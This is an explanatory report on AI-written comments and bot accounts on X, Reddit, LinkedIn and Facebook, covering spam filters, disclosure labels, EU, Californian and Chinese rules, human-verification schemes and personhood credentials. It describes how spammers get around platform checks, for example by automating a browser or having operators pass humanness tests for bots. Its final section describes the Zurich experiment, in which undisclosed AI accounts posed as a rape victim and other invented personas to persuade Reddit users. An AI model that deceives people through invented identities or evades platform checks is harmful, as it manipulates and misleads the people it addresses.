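On February 23, X restricted automated replies. According to X's documentation, a customer on an ordinary plan can reply through the API only if the author of the original post has "explicitly summoned the replying account" by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts. Cubbins reports that enterprise customers and public-utility apps are exempt, and that software may still publish posts that aren't replies. Bier called the change a way to "close the front door". X's *Create or Edit Post* says that software needs an enterprise plan to publish quote-posts,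 which republish someone's post with a comment above it. Without this restriction, operators could have moved their uninvited comments to quote-posts.

One strength of the rule is that X only has to check whether the author invited the account, and doesn't have to judge whether the reply is spam or written by AI. Cubbins predicted that scripts sending instant AI replies would "completely fail", but that is true only of scripts that use the API. A program that controls a browser can still click the reply button, and five months later X found 42,000 accounts automating replies.

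X suspends accounts for that kind of automation. Social Media Today quotes Bier's warning that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and all associated ones, even if the owner is only experimenting. Suspending linked accounts makes it harder for a spammer to switch to a spare, but it also means a mistake does more harm, since someone who runs a personal account, a company account and one experimental bot could lose all three.

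### Bier's doubts about detection

In March 2026 Bier was still saying that the economic incentive for spam would soon disappear. According to DigitalToday, he later said that no technology could solve spam replies to cryptocurrency accounts, and that as much as 80% of crypto activity might be bots. By then X had removed about 1.7 million spam bots in a year and introduced a dislike button to help filter out poor replies. Bier was talking about one especially lucrative subject, but the difficulty he cited, telling bots from real users at scale, applies elsewhere too.

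His alternative was to restrict who may reply. X was testing a setting for its most expensive subscription that would limit replies to an author's followers and their followers. This avoids classifying comments, but it also shuts out strangers, including any who could answer a question. If the setting works as DigitalToday describes, a bot could qualify by following any of the author's followers. X would need another condition to keep out a determined operator, such as requiring someone in the author's network to follow the account.

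X removed 42,000 accounts in a single sweep in July, a large number for one sweep but about what it removed every nine days, on average, the previous year. Some spammers had been generating their replies with Grok, X's own chatbot. When a user mentioned this, Bier answered that X had blocked "the Grok one" the day before. He didn't say whether any of the 42,000 accounts had used it. Blocking one method of using Grok wouldn't stop spammers from generating replies with another model and posting them through a browser.

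According to Search Engine Journal, Bier told users that X now countered a new spam method within 12 to 18 hours, whereas under the old Twitter it might have lasted for months. If X had been that fast with the "great trader" spammer, who changed methods 40 times in six months, the spammer would still have had 20 to 30 days of working time. Replies that cost almost nothing to write could easily pay for themselves in that time. A faster response reduces the return on each method but doesn't stop the spammer from looking for the next one.

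### Reddit's language-model filters

Spammers on Reddit increasingly want to influence chatbots as well as readers. On July 6, Reddit announced that it was using language models to find coordinated fake behaviour and artificial enthusiasm that older systems had missed. It also checks accounts at sign-up so it can stop some before they post, and asks suspicious accounts to show that a person runs them.

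Reddit's improved automated systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* says the 20% drop was from the previous three months. The year-over-year comparison is more likely to be right, since Social Media Today also reports it.

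Reddit says it prevents 23 million views of spam a day. This is an estimate, because nobody can count how many people would have seen a removed comment. If the 25,000 posts and comments accounted for all of those views, they would have averaged 920 views each. That is plausible for a post in a large community but high for a comment deep in a thread. PPC Land, citing a June post by Reddit's chief executive, gives the figure as "up to 23 million", so it may be a peak rather than a typical day's total.

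The number of accounts a platform removes is a poor guide to how many automated comments people would otherwise have read. In April Reddit said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day, four times the number of posts and comments in the July announcement. Most of those accounts may never have posted anything visible, or the two totals may cover different systems. Many bots don't comment at all, and Reddit also cancels nearly two million inauthentic votes a day. Such votes can push a planted recommendation to the top of a thread even when a person wrote it.

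Social Media Today reports that Reddit reduced false positives by more than 40%. These announcements rarely include such a figure, but without a starting rate, it could mean a fall from 5% to 3% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. Out of a million legitimate comments, 30,000 would still be wrongly flagged in the first case and 600 in the second. It is also unclear from the report whether the reduction applies to spam, hate speech or both.

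### Moderators and marketers

Volunteer moderators, rather than automated filters, were responsible for more than 52% of post and comment removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, though that figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, not just automated comments. Reddit gives moderators tools for identifying likely spam accounts, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts*. The moderators of one health and self-experimentation community changed their policy partly because of coordinated marketing.

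Since 2025 Reddit users have been able to hide their posting history, which has made volunteer moderators' job harder. PPC Land reported that moderators had seen bot farms taking advantage of the feature. Reddit's own systems can still read the hidden comments, and moderators can see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts or comments in their community. But a reader who suspects an account of recommending the same product in 20 communities can't check its hidden history, so moderators may get fewer useful reports. The feature also protects people who discuss an illness in one community and their job in another, which is a reason to keep it.

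Marketers are adapting to the filters. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the startup's posts within a day of their being posted and that Reddit had since removed some of them. Ahmed responded by regularly publishing new material. If a chatbot picks up a recommendation before Reddit deletes it, the customer may already have got what it paid for. Some of Ahmed's customers also create and moderate their own communities on niche subjects. Because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators to remove promotion, these customers' posts are less likely to be taken down there.

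### Mistakes and lost tools

The best-documented mistake is a single case on X. During the July clean-up, a user reported getting a notice that their account was spam immediately after they complained that an app was a scam. The user said they requested a review and were reinstated about 12 hours later. They saw no clear connection between the complaint and the notice, but a filter that has learned to associate such words with spam might easily flag people who warn others about it. One case can't establish how often this happens, and even a count of successful appeals would miss some mistakes, because some people give up or never notice the penalty.

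Developers have lost legitimate uses of X's API. The February rule depends on how a reply reaches X, so it applies equally to a spam script and to an app in which a person writes and approves each reply. A small service that corrected misinformation or offered help without being asked would need an exemption or an enterprise plan. Bier said that X wanted to support legitimate agents but that doing it properly would take time. He advised people to wait before connecting their bots, or to use the official API if the need was critical.

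Damage from wrongful reports would be harder to see on LinkedIn. Tubefilter (2026) quotes Srinivasan as saying that people should get feedback from other members, "not just have an AI detector review it and get it wrong". LinkedIn therefore planned to tell authors privately when others had marked their posts as slop. The notice will appear in a post's analytics, according to TechCentral.ie. LinkedIn says it has safeguards against people who misuse reports to harm others, but it does not disclose how reports affect a post's reach.

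Authors can't learn from a notice about other members' reports that a classifier has lowered a comment's ranking. Someone whose careful but formulaic English resembles AI writing could get fewer replies for months and conclude that nobody was interested. LinkedIn could measure this harm without revealing how its system works by restoring a random sample of demoted comments to their normal position and checking whether readers found them useful.

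## Rules and labels that disclose AI comments and bot accounts

A platform can leave an AI comment up and tell readers that AI wrote it, instead of demoting or deleting it. Platforms and lawmakers have written many disclosure rules, but most cover automated accounts or realistic images, video and sound. Few apply to a comment that a person pastes in from a chatbot.

### Labels on accounts and labels on texts

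In the heat-pump thread, a label on the account that recommended the thermostat would show that software posted the comment, while a label on the comment itself would show that a language model wrote it. Either can be true without the other. For example, a weather service's bot may post forecasts that a meteorologist wrote.

Who adds the label also matters. A comment's author knows how it was written but may gain from hiding that, and the platform usually has to guess.

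| Label | What readers learn | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| On the account, added by its operator | Software runs the account | Dishonest operators leave it off |
| On the account, imposed by the platform | The platform believes that software runs the account | The platform misses well-disguised bots and may mislabel unusually active people |
| On the text, added by its author | The author says that AI was involved | Authors forget, hide it or disagree about what counts |
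| On the text, imposed by the platform | A detector or a hidden mark pointed to AI | The platform labels some human comments and misses some AI ones |

Suppose a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 comments, and 30 of those 100 are labelled as AI-generated. Of the 970 unlabelled comments, 70 are AI-generated, or 7.2%. The share among all comments is 10%, so a reader learns very little from the absence of a label. If 90 of the 100 were labelled, the share among unlabelled comments would fall to about 1%.

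If a platform used the detector from the earlier base-rate example to label comments in the thread, 45 of its 125 labels would be on comments that people wrote. With each wrong label, the platform would publicly accuse someone of passing off a machine's words as their own.

Platforms can identify AI-generated images and video more easily than AI-generated text, because many AI tools attach hidden data to the image and video files they produce. Text copied from a chatbot carries no such data. A watermark in the choice of words can survive copying, but it is hard to detect in a short comment.

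### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the [App] label on March 25, 2026, in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land. It marks accounts that use automation in ways Reddit permits. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions: "Developer Platform App" for software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or their developers have registered. The label applies to the account, so it covers text comments and everything else the account posts.

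Reddit notified the accounts it had identified and asked developers to register the rest. It offered some developers a bounty for moving to its own platform if they registered by the end of June. It also encouraged people to keep automation and personal comments on separate accounts, since a label on a shared account would sometimes be wrong.

Reddit used to label the content that apps posted, but on March 31 it moved the labels to account profiles. Social Media Today describes the label as part of the username, which would keep it visible beside each comment. Many readers would miss it if they had to open the profile to see it.

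Reddit's bot label doesn't show whether AI wrote a comment. A script that converts miles to kilometres gets the same label as a bot that writes with a language model, while a member who pastes in a chatbot's answer gets none. Reddit did this deliberately because it accepts AI tools as part of how its users communicate.

The operator of the thermostat account has a reason not to register it, since a bot label would show that the satisfied customer isn't real. Reddit threatens undeclared bots with restrictions and bans, but it can only act against those it detects. The label therefore mainly identifies bots whose owners cooperate, and how much a missing label tells readers depends on how well Reddit detects undeclared bots.

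### X's rules for bots and its test of AI labels

X requires more of bot operators. Under its developer guidelines, they must turn on an "Automated" label on the bot's profile, state in its bio that it is a bot and who operates it, and link to an account that a person manages. The bot must stop if a user tells it to. Operators also need X's approval before launching a bot that posts AI-generated replies, and even an approved bot may not impersonate a human.

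These rules cover text, and readers can open a bot's profile to find out who is responsible for it. However, the guidelines include no separate label for AI replies, so "Automated" could mean a language model or a fixed template. The rules also do little about spammers who automate a browser. X bans that kind of automation outright, and someone already risking permanent suspension gains nothing by adding a label. A person who pastes in AI replies by hand isn't running an automated account and doesn't need a label.

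In November 2026 X presented AI labels that it would attach to posts itself. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that they will show whether and how AI was used and explain why X's system flagged the post. The explanation gives creators something specific to dispute, and X can use their objections to train the system. Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, said the company had come to rely more on automated tagging because it is much faster.

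Objections can help X find human work wrongly labeled as AI, but not AI-generated posts that lack a label, since the people who posted them won't complain. Some people will also dispute correct labels, so X can't treat every objection as evidence of a mistake.

It is unclear whether X will label text-only posts and replies. Disputes over such labels would be hard to settle, because someone who typed a 30-word reply straight into the app usually has no draft to show, while a photographer can often produce the original file. X might be able to tell whether the author typed or pasted the text, but people also paste drafts they wrote themselves.

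### Facebook's penalty for leaving the label off

Facebook relies on creators to label their own AI-generated content and penalises those who don't. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the rules Facebook announced in December. When Facebook detects realistic AI-generated visuals or audio without the required label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the creator, who can either add the label or request a review. Creators who repeatedly omit the label face restrictions on their whole profile or Page.

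A creator's incentive to label AI videos depends on how often Facebook catches people who don't. Suppose a label reduces a creator's views by 10% and being caught without one reduces them by 60%. Hiding the use of AI then gets more views on average as long as the chance of being caught is below one in six. The penalty also gives creators whom Facebook flags by mistake a reason to falsely declare that AI made their video, since this might restore its reach sooner than waiting for a review.

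These rules don't cover written comments. Before the December change, Meta's help page gave examples of what needed a label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, a recording of two people talking and a song with AI-generated vocals. An unlabelled AI video about heat pumps could therefore lose its reach while 200 AI-generated comments under it stayed within the rules.

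Facebook also has an account label, "AI-generated Page", and limits the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person but don't carry the label. The label describes what a Page publishes, so automated comments alone wouldn't require a Page with real photographs to carry it.

### Platform rules that mention text

For *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao, Ahmed and colleagues collected policies, help pages and announcements from 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content, but only 14 had rules or recommendations about users disclosing it.

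Platforms' rules on disclosing AI content often left out text. Six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, focused on realistic media that could mislead viewers. TikTok's definition of AI-generated content listed images, video and audio but not writing. Behance and Flickr, two sites for sharing visual work, encouraged disclosure but did not require it. Medium and the Japanese art site Pixiv were among the exceptions, as their rules expressly included text.

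At the time, neither LinkedIn nor X required users to disclose AI content, though both said they labelled some of it themselves. LinkedIn's method relied on metadata in media files, so it doesn't help with comments. Yet LinkedIn has by far the highest estimated share of AI-generated comments among platforms with available figures.

Two sites in the survey banned AI text. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, prohibited AI-generated and AI-assisted content everywhere except in users' profiles, partly because people who wanted an AI's answer could have asked for one themselves. The review site Yelp prohibited using AI to write or revise reviews.

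The rules also differ on where help ends and authorship begins. The neighbour who had a chatbot smooth the grammar of a comment about heat pumps would break Yelp's rule if the comment were a review. Medium exempted grammar and spelling checkers, help with outlines and fact-checking. Pixiv required a label only when AI had done all or most of the work, so unlabelled text there may still have involved AI.

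Enforcement was weaker than the rules' wording suggests. Medium and Yelp relied more on limiting the reach of AI text than on finding and removing all of it, which Gao and colleagues see as a practical response to unreliable detection. Of the 13 platforms that added labels automatically, only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal a wrong label. The study covers what companies had written down, and some may do more or less in practice.

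### Rules that communities make

Volunteer-run communities and smaller sites have been more willing to regulate AI-written text. Hacker News bans comments that AI wrote or edited. Reddit communities set their own standards, and r/changemyview, a debating community, bars undisclosed AI-generated text.

A complete ban discourages honesty, because an author who admits to using a chatbot loses the comment, while one who says nothing will often keep it. A disclosure rule lets honest authors stay in the discussion, but people may still hide their use of AI if they expect readers to think less of a labelled comment. Gao and colleagues cite research in which labels sometimes increased trust and engagement and sometimes reduced them. Under either rule, moderators still have to recognise the AI text that people don't disclose.

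### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers text as well as other media. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes.

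Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time of the first interaction. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks as an example. Neither a sentence in the terms of service nor a vague label such as "assistant" is enough. Providers can skip the notice when the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left".

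Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. They don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or very short outputs such as single words. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The law requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect one in a 40-word comment.

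Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety. It doesn't cover short texts that communicate no real knowledge, opinion or fact, so a comment like "Great insights, thanks for sharing!" needs no label.

Deployers can also omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance of the text, including the facts. The European Commission says that checking spelling and grammar doesn't count as review, and that the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find.

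### A pasted comment and a bot's comment under EU law

A forum member who pastes a chatbot's answer into a thread about heat pumps probably has no duty to disclose it. The chatbot's provider must make sure that the member knows it is AI, but this duty doesn't extend to the other people in the thread, because the European Commission doesn't count passing on AI output as direct interaction. The provider must also mark the text, but readers would have to run a check to find the mark. Only deployers have to add a visible label, and someone commenting in a personal capacity isn't a deployer.

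The guidelines' exclusion for personal use covers even individuals who spread deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) on social media in a personal capacity. heise's *AI Transparency* reported that an earlier draft would have required a label on private content on social platforms if it could influence political opinion. The July text doesn't include that condition in its section on personal use.

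If the member installs heat pumps for a living and comments to attract customers, the use is professional. The Commission excludes advertising from the labelling rule if it makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, but a claim that heat pumps cut emissions might bring the comment under the rule. An installer who checked the facts and posted under the firm's name might still qualify for the exception for human review.

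The thermostat bot is a much clearer case. Whoever built it and put it into service under their own name is its provider, even if it uses another company's language model, and must build in a disclosure. This duty applies even to hobbyists, because the exclusion for personal use covers only deployers. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, should also disclose whom they are acting for. Readers could then see that the recommendation came from, say, the thermostat's manufacturer.

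Under Article 50(1), the commercial reply tools described earlier need a disclosure if they post AI-generated replies automatically, but not if the customer properly reviews each suggestion and posts it personally. Merely giving a person the option to step in isn't enough to avoid the duty. However, an authority would find it hard to tell whether a customer had reviewed a reply carefully or just clicked to post it.

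Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever limit applies to them. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. But a national authority can't fine an operator it can't identify, and the anonymous spammers whom platforms struggle to find are unlikely to register. A platform that only hosts AI comments isn't a deployer. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve labels and help users recognise AI content, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

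Article 50 doesn't apply to AI systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research, or to what those systems write. Someone testing whether people can tell such a system from a human therefore doesn't have to disclose that it is AI. Research ethics and data protection law still apply.

### California and China

California's 2018 bot law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions come from something other than a person.

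The pasted heat-pump answer falls outside that definition, even if the person who posted it sells heat pumps. The thermostat bot meets the definition, but its operator breaks the law only if they intend to deceive, which a prosecutor would have to prove. An undisclosed bot that argues about films is legal under this law because it isn't used to sell anything or influence an election.

China requires labels on AI-generated content whether a person or a bot posts it. Gao and colleagues describe it as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content in any public online space. The rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI services to label the text they generate and people who publish that text to declare that it is AI-generated. Platforms must check for hidden marks and other signs of AI, and add their own notices to content that is, or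 may be, AI-generated.

Both the pasted answer and the thermostat recommendation would therefore need a label in China. The rules forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but anyone can delete one from a copied paragraph in a second. The platform then has to judge whether AI wrote the comment from a few dozen words and whatever it knows about the account.

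## Checking that a person is behind an account

A platform can check whether a person is behind the account that posted a comment, instead of judging from a few dozen words whether AI wrote it. This check, called human verification, works equally well however good language models become at writing. It also applies to votes, which contain no text for a detector to analyze.

### Digg's closure and return

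Fake votes were among the problems at Digg, a site where people share and vote on links. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025 and opened a new version to the public in January 2026. They had expected bots and, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, planned to combine AI with "multiple verification cues", and perhaps to ask people to prove they owned a product before joining a community about it.

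Digg closed on March 13. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside vendors' tools, but "none of it was enough". Digg could no longer trust that its votes and comments were real.

Besides blaming bots, Mezzell said Digg had underestimated how attached people were to the communities they already belonged to elsewhere. The company's post on X, quoted by Daily Dot, said only that Digg hadn't "found the right product-market fit yet" and didn't blame bots. A start-up has an obvious reason to prefer blaming a problem across the whole internet to saying that too few people wanted its product. Mezzell also didn't say how many votes or comments were automated, or what the vendors had checked, so Digg's failure is weak evidence about whether stricter verification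 would have saved the site.

Digg returned in May as a different product. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes a site that gathers news about AI by following 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures on X. Rose, who had become chief executive, didn't explain how it would keep bots out, but a site that starts from a chosen list of people depends less on strangers' votes.

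### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

Twelve days after Digg closed, Reddit (2026) announced that it would ask some accounts to show that a person was behind them. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that most users would never be asked. Reddit asks when something suggests that an account isn't human, such as signs that a web agent (an AI program that operates a browser) is using it.

Complaints from other users can add to that suspicion. Huffman wanted Reddit to consider replies such as "nice post, bot", since many people complain that way instead of filing a report. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) notes that people could abuse this by calling someone with an unpopular opinion a bot.

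Reddit began with passkeys and checks on the user's device, such as Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit was also considering World ID, a credential based on iris scans. Huffman called government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" method. Reddit uses it where age verification laws require it, as in the UK, Australia and, according to Slashdot, some US states. Huffman prefers to have an outside service run any of these checks, so that Reddit doesn't learn who the user is and the service doesn't learn their username.

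An account that can't pass the check "may be restricted". Huffman's post doesn't explain what a restriction involves or how to appeal one. PPC Land describes a user who was worried because Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated, and she never got it back, even after sending videos of herself.

It's hard to tell how well Reddit's system is working. Its July update, as summarised by Global Dating Insights (2026), gave figures for blocked spam and removed votes but none for human verification. The most useful figures would be how many accounts Reddit challenged, how many passed, and how many of those later turned out to be bots.

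Operators can step in to pass the check for their bots, which matters because the challenged accounts were suspicious to begin with. Suppose Reddit challenges 1,000 accounts, of which 900 are bots and 100 belong to ordinary people. If 95 of the people pass, and operators pass the check for just 10% of the bots, then 185 accounts pass and almost half of them are bots.

Checking only suspicious accounts also misses bots that look ordinary. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that a company can buy an old account, post as a satisfied customer and pay for upvotes at two cents each. By its estimate, about 40 cents' worth would lift the post into the range that chatbots quote. This assumes Reddit doesn't discard the votes, but a buyer who loses 40 cents can easily try again.

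### What passing a check proves

Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* reports that Huffman has described the aim as finding out whether there is "actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools they use. A passkey comes fairly close to answering that question. When someone sets one up, their device or password manager creates a pair of linked keys for the account. The site gets the public key, and the user keeps the private key. To run a check, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the private key with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device uses that key to sign the number. The site then confirms the signature with the public key. It never receives the face or fingerprint.

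A device-based check normally shows that somebody unlocked the device. Huffman says it proves only that "a human probably did something". A program may be able to imitate the device unless the site requires proof that a known manufacturer made it.

A passkey also doesn't show that different accounts belong to different people. Reddit prohibits people from using scripts or AI to create dozens or hundreds of accounts, but one person can use the same finger to unlock a separate passkey for each account. If a check takes ten seconds, one person could pass it for 1,000 accounts in under three hours.

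More frequent checks would make this much more expensive. If each of those accounts posted 50 comments a day and Reddit asked for a fingerprint each time, the operator would need about 139 hours of work a day, or some 17 people on eight-hour shifts. But every real user would also have to touch a sensor for every comment.

World ID is meant to show that each credential belongs to a different person. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reddit was already considering it in June 2025, according to Semafor's *Reddit considers iris scanning Orb developed by a Sam Altman startup*. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises. The Block's *Reddit weighs using eyeball-scanning tech created by World crypto project* explains that the scan produces a unique mark for each person, which can be used to recognise someone who comes back for a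 second credential. Huffman notes that World ID also has versions that don't use the Orb, and those may not be as good at proving uniqueness.

Uniqueness becomes harder to check as more people enrol. Suppose an iris system wrongly matches two people once in a billion comparisons. With 10 million people enrolled, a newcomer has about a 1% chance of being wrongly matched to one of them. With 100 million, the chance is almost 10%. The company could require a closer match, but then more people would be able to enrol twice.

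A government ID establishes a legal identity, but the platform may learn little of it. Reddit checks UK users' ages through a company called Persona. According to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*, Persona keeps uploaded photos or IDs for at most seven days, and Reddit keeps only the user's date of birth and the fact that they passed. Reddit can't tell from those records whether one passport holder has verified five accounts, so Persona would have to compare the documents to find out.

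| Check | What passing it shows | What one person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey unlocked with a face, fingerprint or PIN | Somebody probably unlocked the device | Verify any number of accounts |
| Iris-based credential | The credential belongs to one enrolled person | Let software or somebody else use the account |
| Government ID | The user presented a document for a particular legal identity | Verify several accounts, unless somebody compares the documents, and let others use them |

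No check in the table shows who wrote a comment. Suppose the member of the heat-pump thread who pasted in a chatbot's answer has a passkey, has visited an Orb and has uploaded a passport. All three checks are correct, but the advice still comes from a chatbot, and the person who posted it has never owned a heat pump. If the site put a "verified human" badge beside the answer, some readers would probably assume a person had written it.

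Huffman accepts this limitation, since Reddit allows people to post AI-written comments.

A check also confirms only that a person was present when the check took place. The operator of the thermostat account could touch a sensor on Monday and let software post for the rest of the week.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove to websites that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer checks once that someone is a person and doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then show any site that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The issuer could be a government or another trusted institution, and it wouldn't have to use biometrics. Some of the researchers worked for companies with an interest in the subject, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the digital identity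 company SpruceID.

The proposal has two requirements that seem to conflict. Each person may have only a limited number of credentials, but nobody should be able to track a person from one site to another, even if the sites and the issuer share their records. A national ID number would meet the first requirement but not the second, because every site would see the same number.

Cryptography can satisfy both. In one common design, the neighbour from the heat-pump thread enrols with an issuer, and their phone generates a long random secret that it never reveals. The phone scrambles the secret and sends the result to the issuer. After checking that the neighbour hasn't enrolled before, the issuer adds the scrambled version to a public list of valid credentials.

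When the neighbour joins the heat-pump forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name:

pseudonym = scramble(secret, site name)

The scrambling is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and site always produce the same pseudonym, so the forum will detect it if the neighbour tries to open a second account. The neighbour gets an unrelated pseudonym on Reddit, and the two sites would find no matches if they compared lists. The issuer can't connect the pseudonyms either, because it never learned the secret.

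The forum also has to check that the neighbour didn't make up the secret. The phone therefore provides a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here, it shows that the secret used for the pseudonym also produced one of the entries on the issuer's list, but not which one.

A site could allow more than one account per person. If Reddit set the limit at five, the phone could include a number from one to five when calculating each pseudonym and prove that the number was in that range. Someone could then discuss an illness under one name and their job under another without the credential linking the two. A sixth account would have to reuse one of the person's five numbers, so its pseudonym would match an existing one.

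The cryptography hides only the link between credentials and accounts. A site may still recognise someone by their browser or internet connection, and Desai and colleagues' work on Reddit comments shows that wording alone can sometimes identify a person. A credential also offers little anonymity if the issuer has enrolled only 40 people.

### Anonymity and exclusion

Even a verification system that protects privacy needs users' trust. PPC Land reports that several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made ID verification mandatory, whatever safeguards it used. A few days before Reddit's announcement, Ohanian wrote that something had to be done about bots, but "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026).

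Some of the resistance to face scanning may come from a misunderstanding, since Face ID doesn't send anyone's face to Reddit. Adler and colleagues see personhood credentials as a way to protect anonymity, because sites might otherwise respond to AI by asking users for their names. The credentials would be a bad choice for a whistleblower, though, if the phone or the issuer's software didn't follow the published design, and few people can check that it does.

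Some people would be unable to get a credential because they have no identity papers or suitable phone, or because a scanner can't read their eyes. Several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence would help. Sites could also let people without a credential post a limited number of comments, say five a day. Bots could use the same allowance, so a generous limit would let in a lot of spam. A strict limit would in practice require regular commenters to get a credential.

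### Issuers and the market for credentials

Issuers would have considerable power, because they could refuse to enrol a dissident or could enrol people who don't exist. A government that wanted 10,000 extra supporters in comment sections could add 10,000 false entries to its list. Accounts can't be traced to particular entries, which protects real users but would also hide the fake ones.

Adler and colleagues envisage a range of issuers, so that a person turned away by one could try another. Sites could also stop accepting credentials from an issuer they distrusted. But someone who obtained credentials from ten issuers could open ten times as many accounts, and each additional issuer would have employees whom a spammer could bribe. Publishing how many credentials each issuer has granted would expose one that had enrolled more people than live in its country, but 10,000 false credentials among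 50 million would be easy to miss.

People could also rent out or sell genuine credentials. The Block reports that World gives new users cryptocurrency for signing up, so even people who have no use for the credential have a reason to enrol, and some of them may let others use it.

Renting accounts from people would still cost a spammer far more than opening them with software. On a site that allowed one account per person, a spammer who wanted 1,000 accounts would have to find 1,000 people. At $5 a month per person, the accounts alone would cost $5,000 a month. That would put many spammers out of business, but a political campaign or a company with an expensive product might consider it cheap.

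People might hesitate to rent out a credential if a ban meant they could never use it on that site again. But a permanent ban would be just as hard on people banned by mistake, who today can often start over with a new email address. Sites could include the year in the pseudonym calculation so that everyone, including spammers, got a fresh start each January.

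## The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with people in r/changemyview, a Reddit debating community with almost four million members. The participants didn't know anyone was studying them. Checking for a human behind each account might not have stopped the experiment, because the researchers could have passed the check themselves.

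The researchers described their results in a short unpublished paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which circulated without their names. According to the paper, AI-generated comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. Public debate has since focused mostly on ethics. Whether the experiment was justified depends partly on how much people learned from it, and the comparison with human comments is weaker evidence than it appears.

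### How the accounts worked

On r/changemyview, users post an opinion, for example that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. Posters award a "delta" (∆) to comments that make them reconsider or modify their opinion. The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion.

Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalization condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers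 had fine-tuned on comments that earned deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared the candidates in pairs, eliminating one each time, until a single reply was left. One of the accounts posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott quotes some of the instructions to the models that the researchers had filed in advance. The models were not to lie about facts or real events, but they could "make up a persona" and describe that persona's past experiences. Trott points out that inventing a past is itself a deception. According to the moderators' announcement, described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives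 Matter, among others.

The researchers said they had reviewed every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful. But their advance plan allowed review "before or shortly after" publication, so a poster could have read a harmful comment before any researcher did. The invented rape victim also passed this review, so the reviewers either weren't looking for false identities or didn't consider this one harmful.

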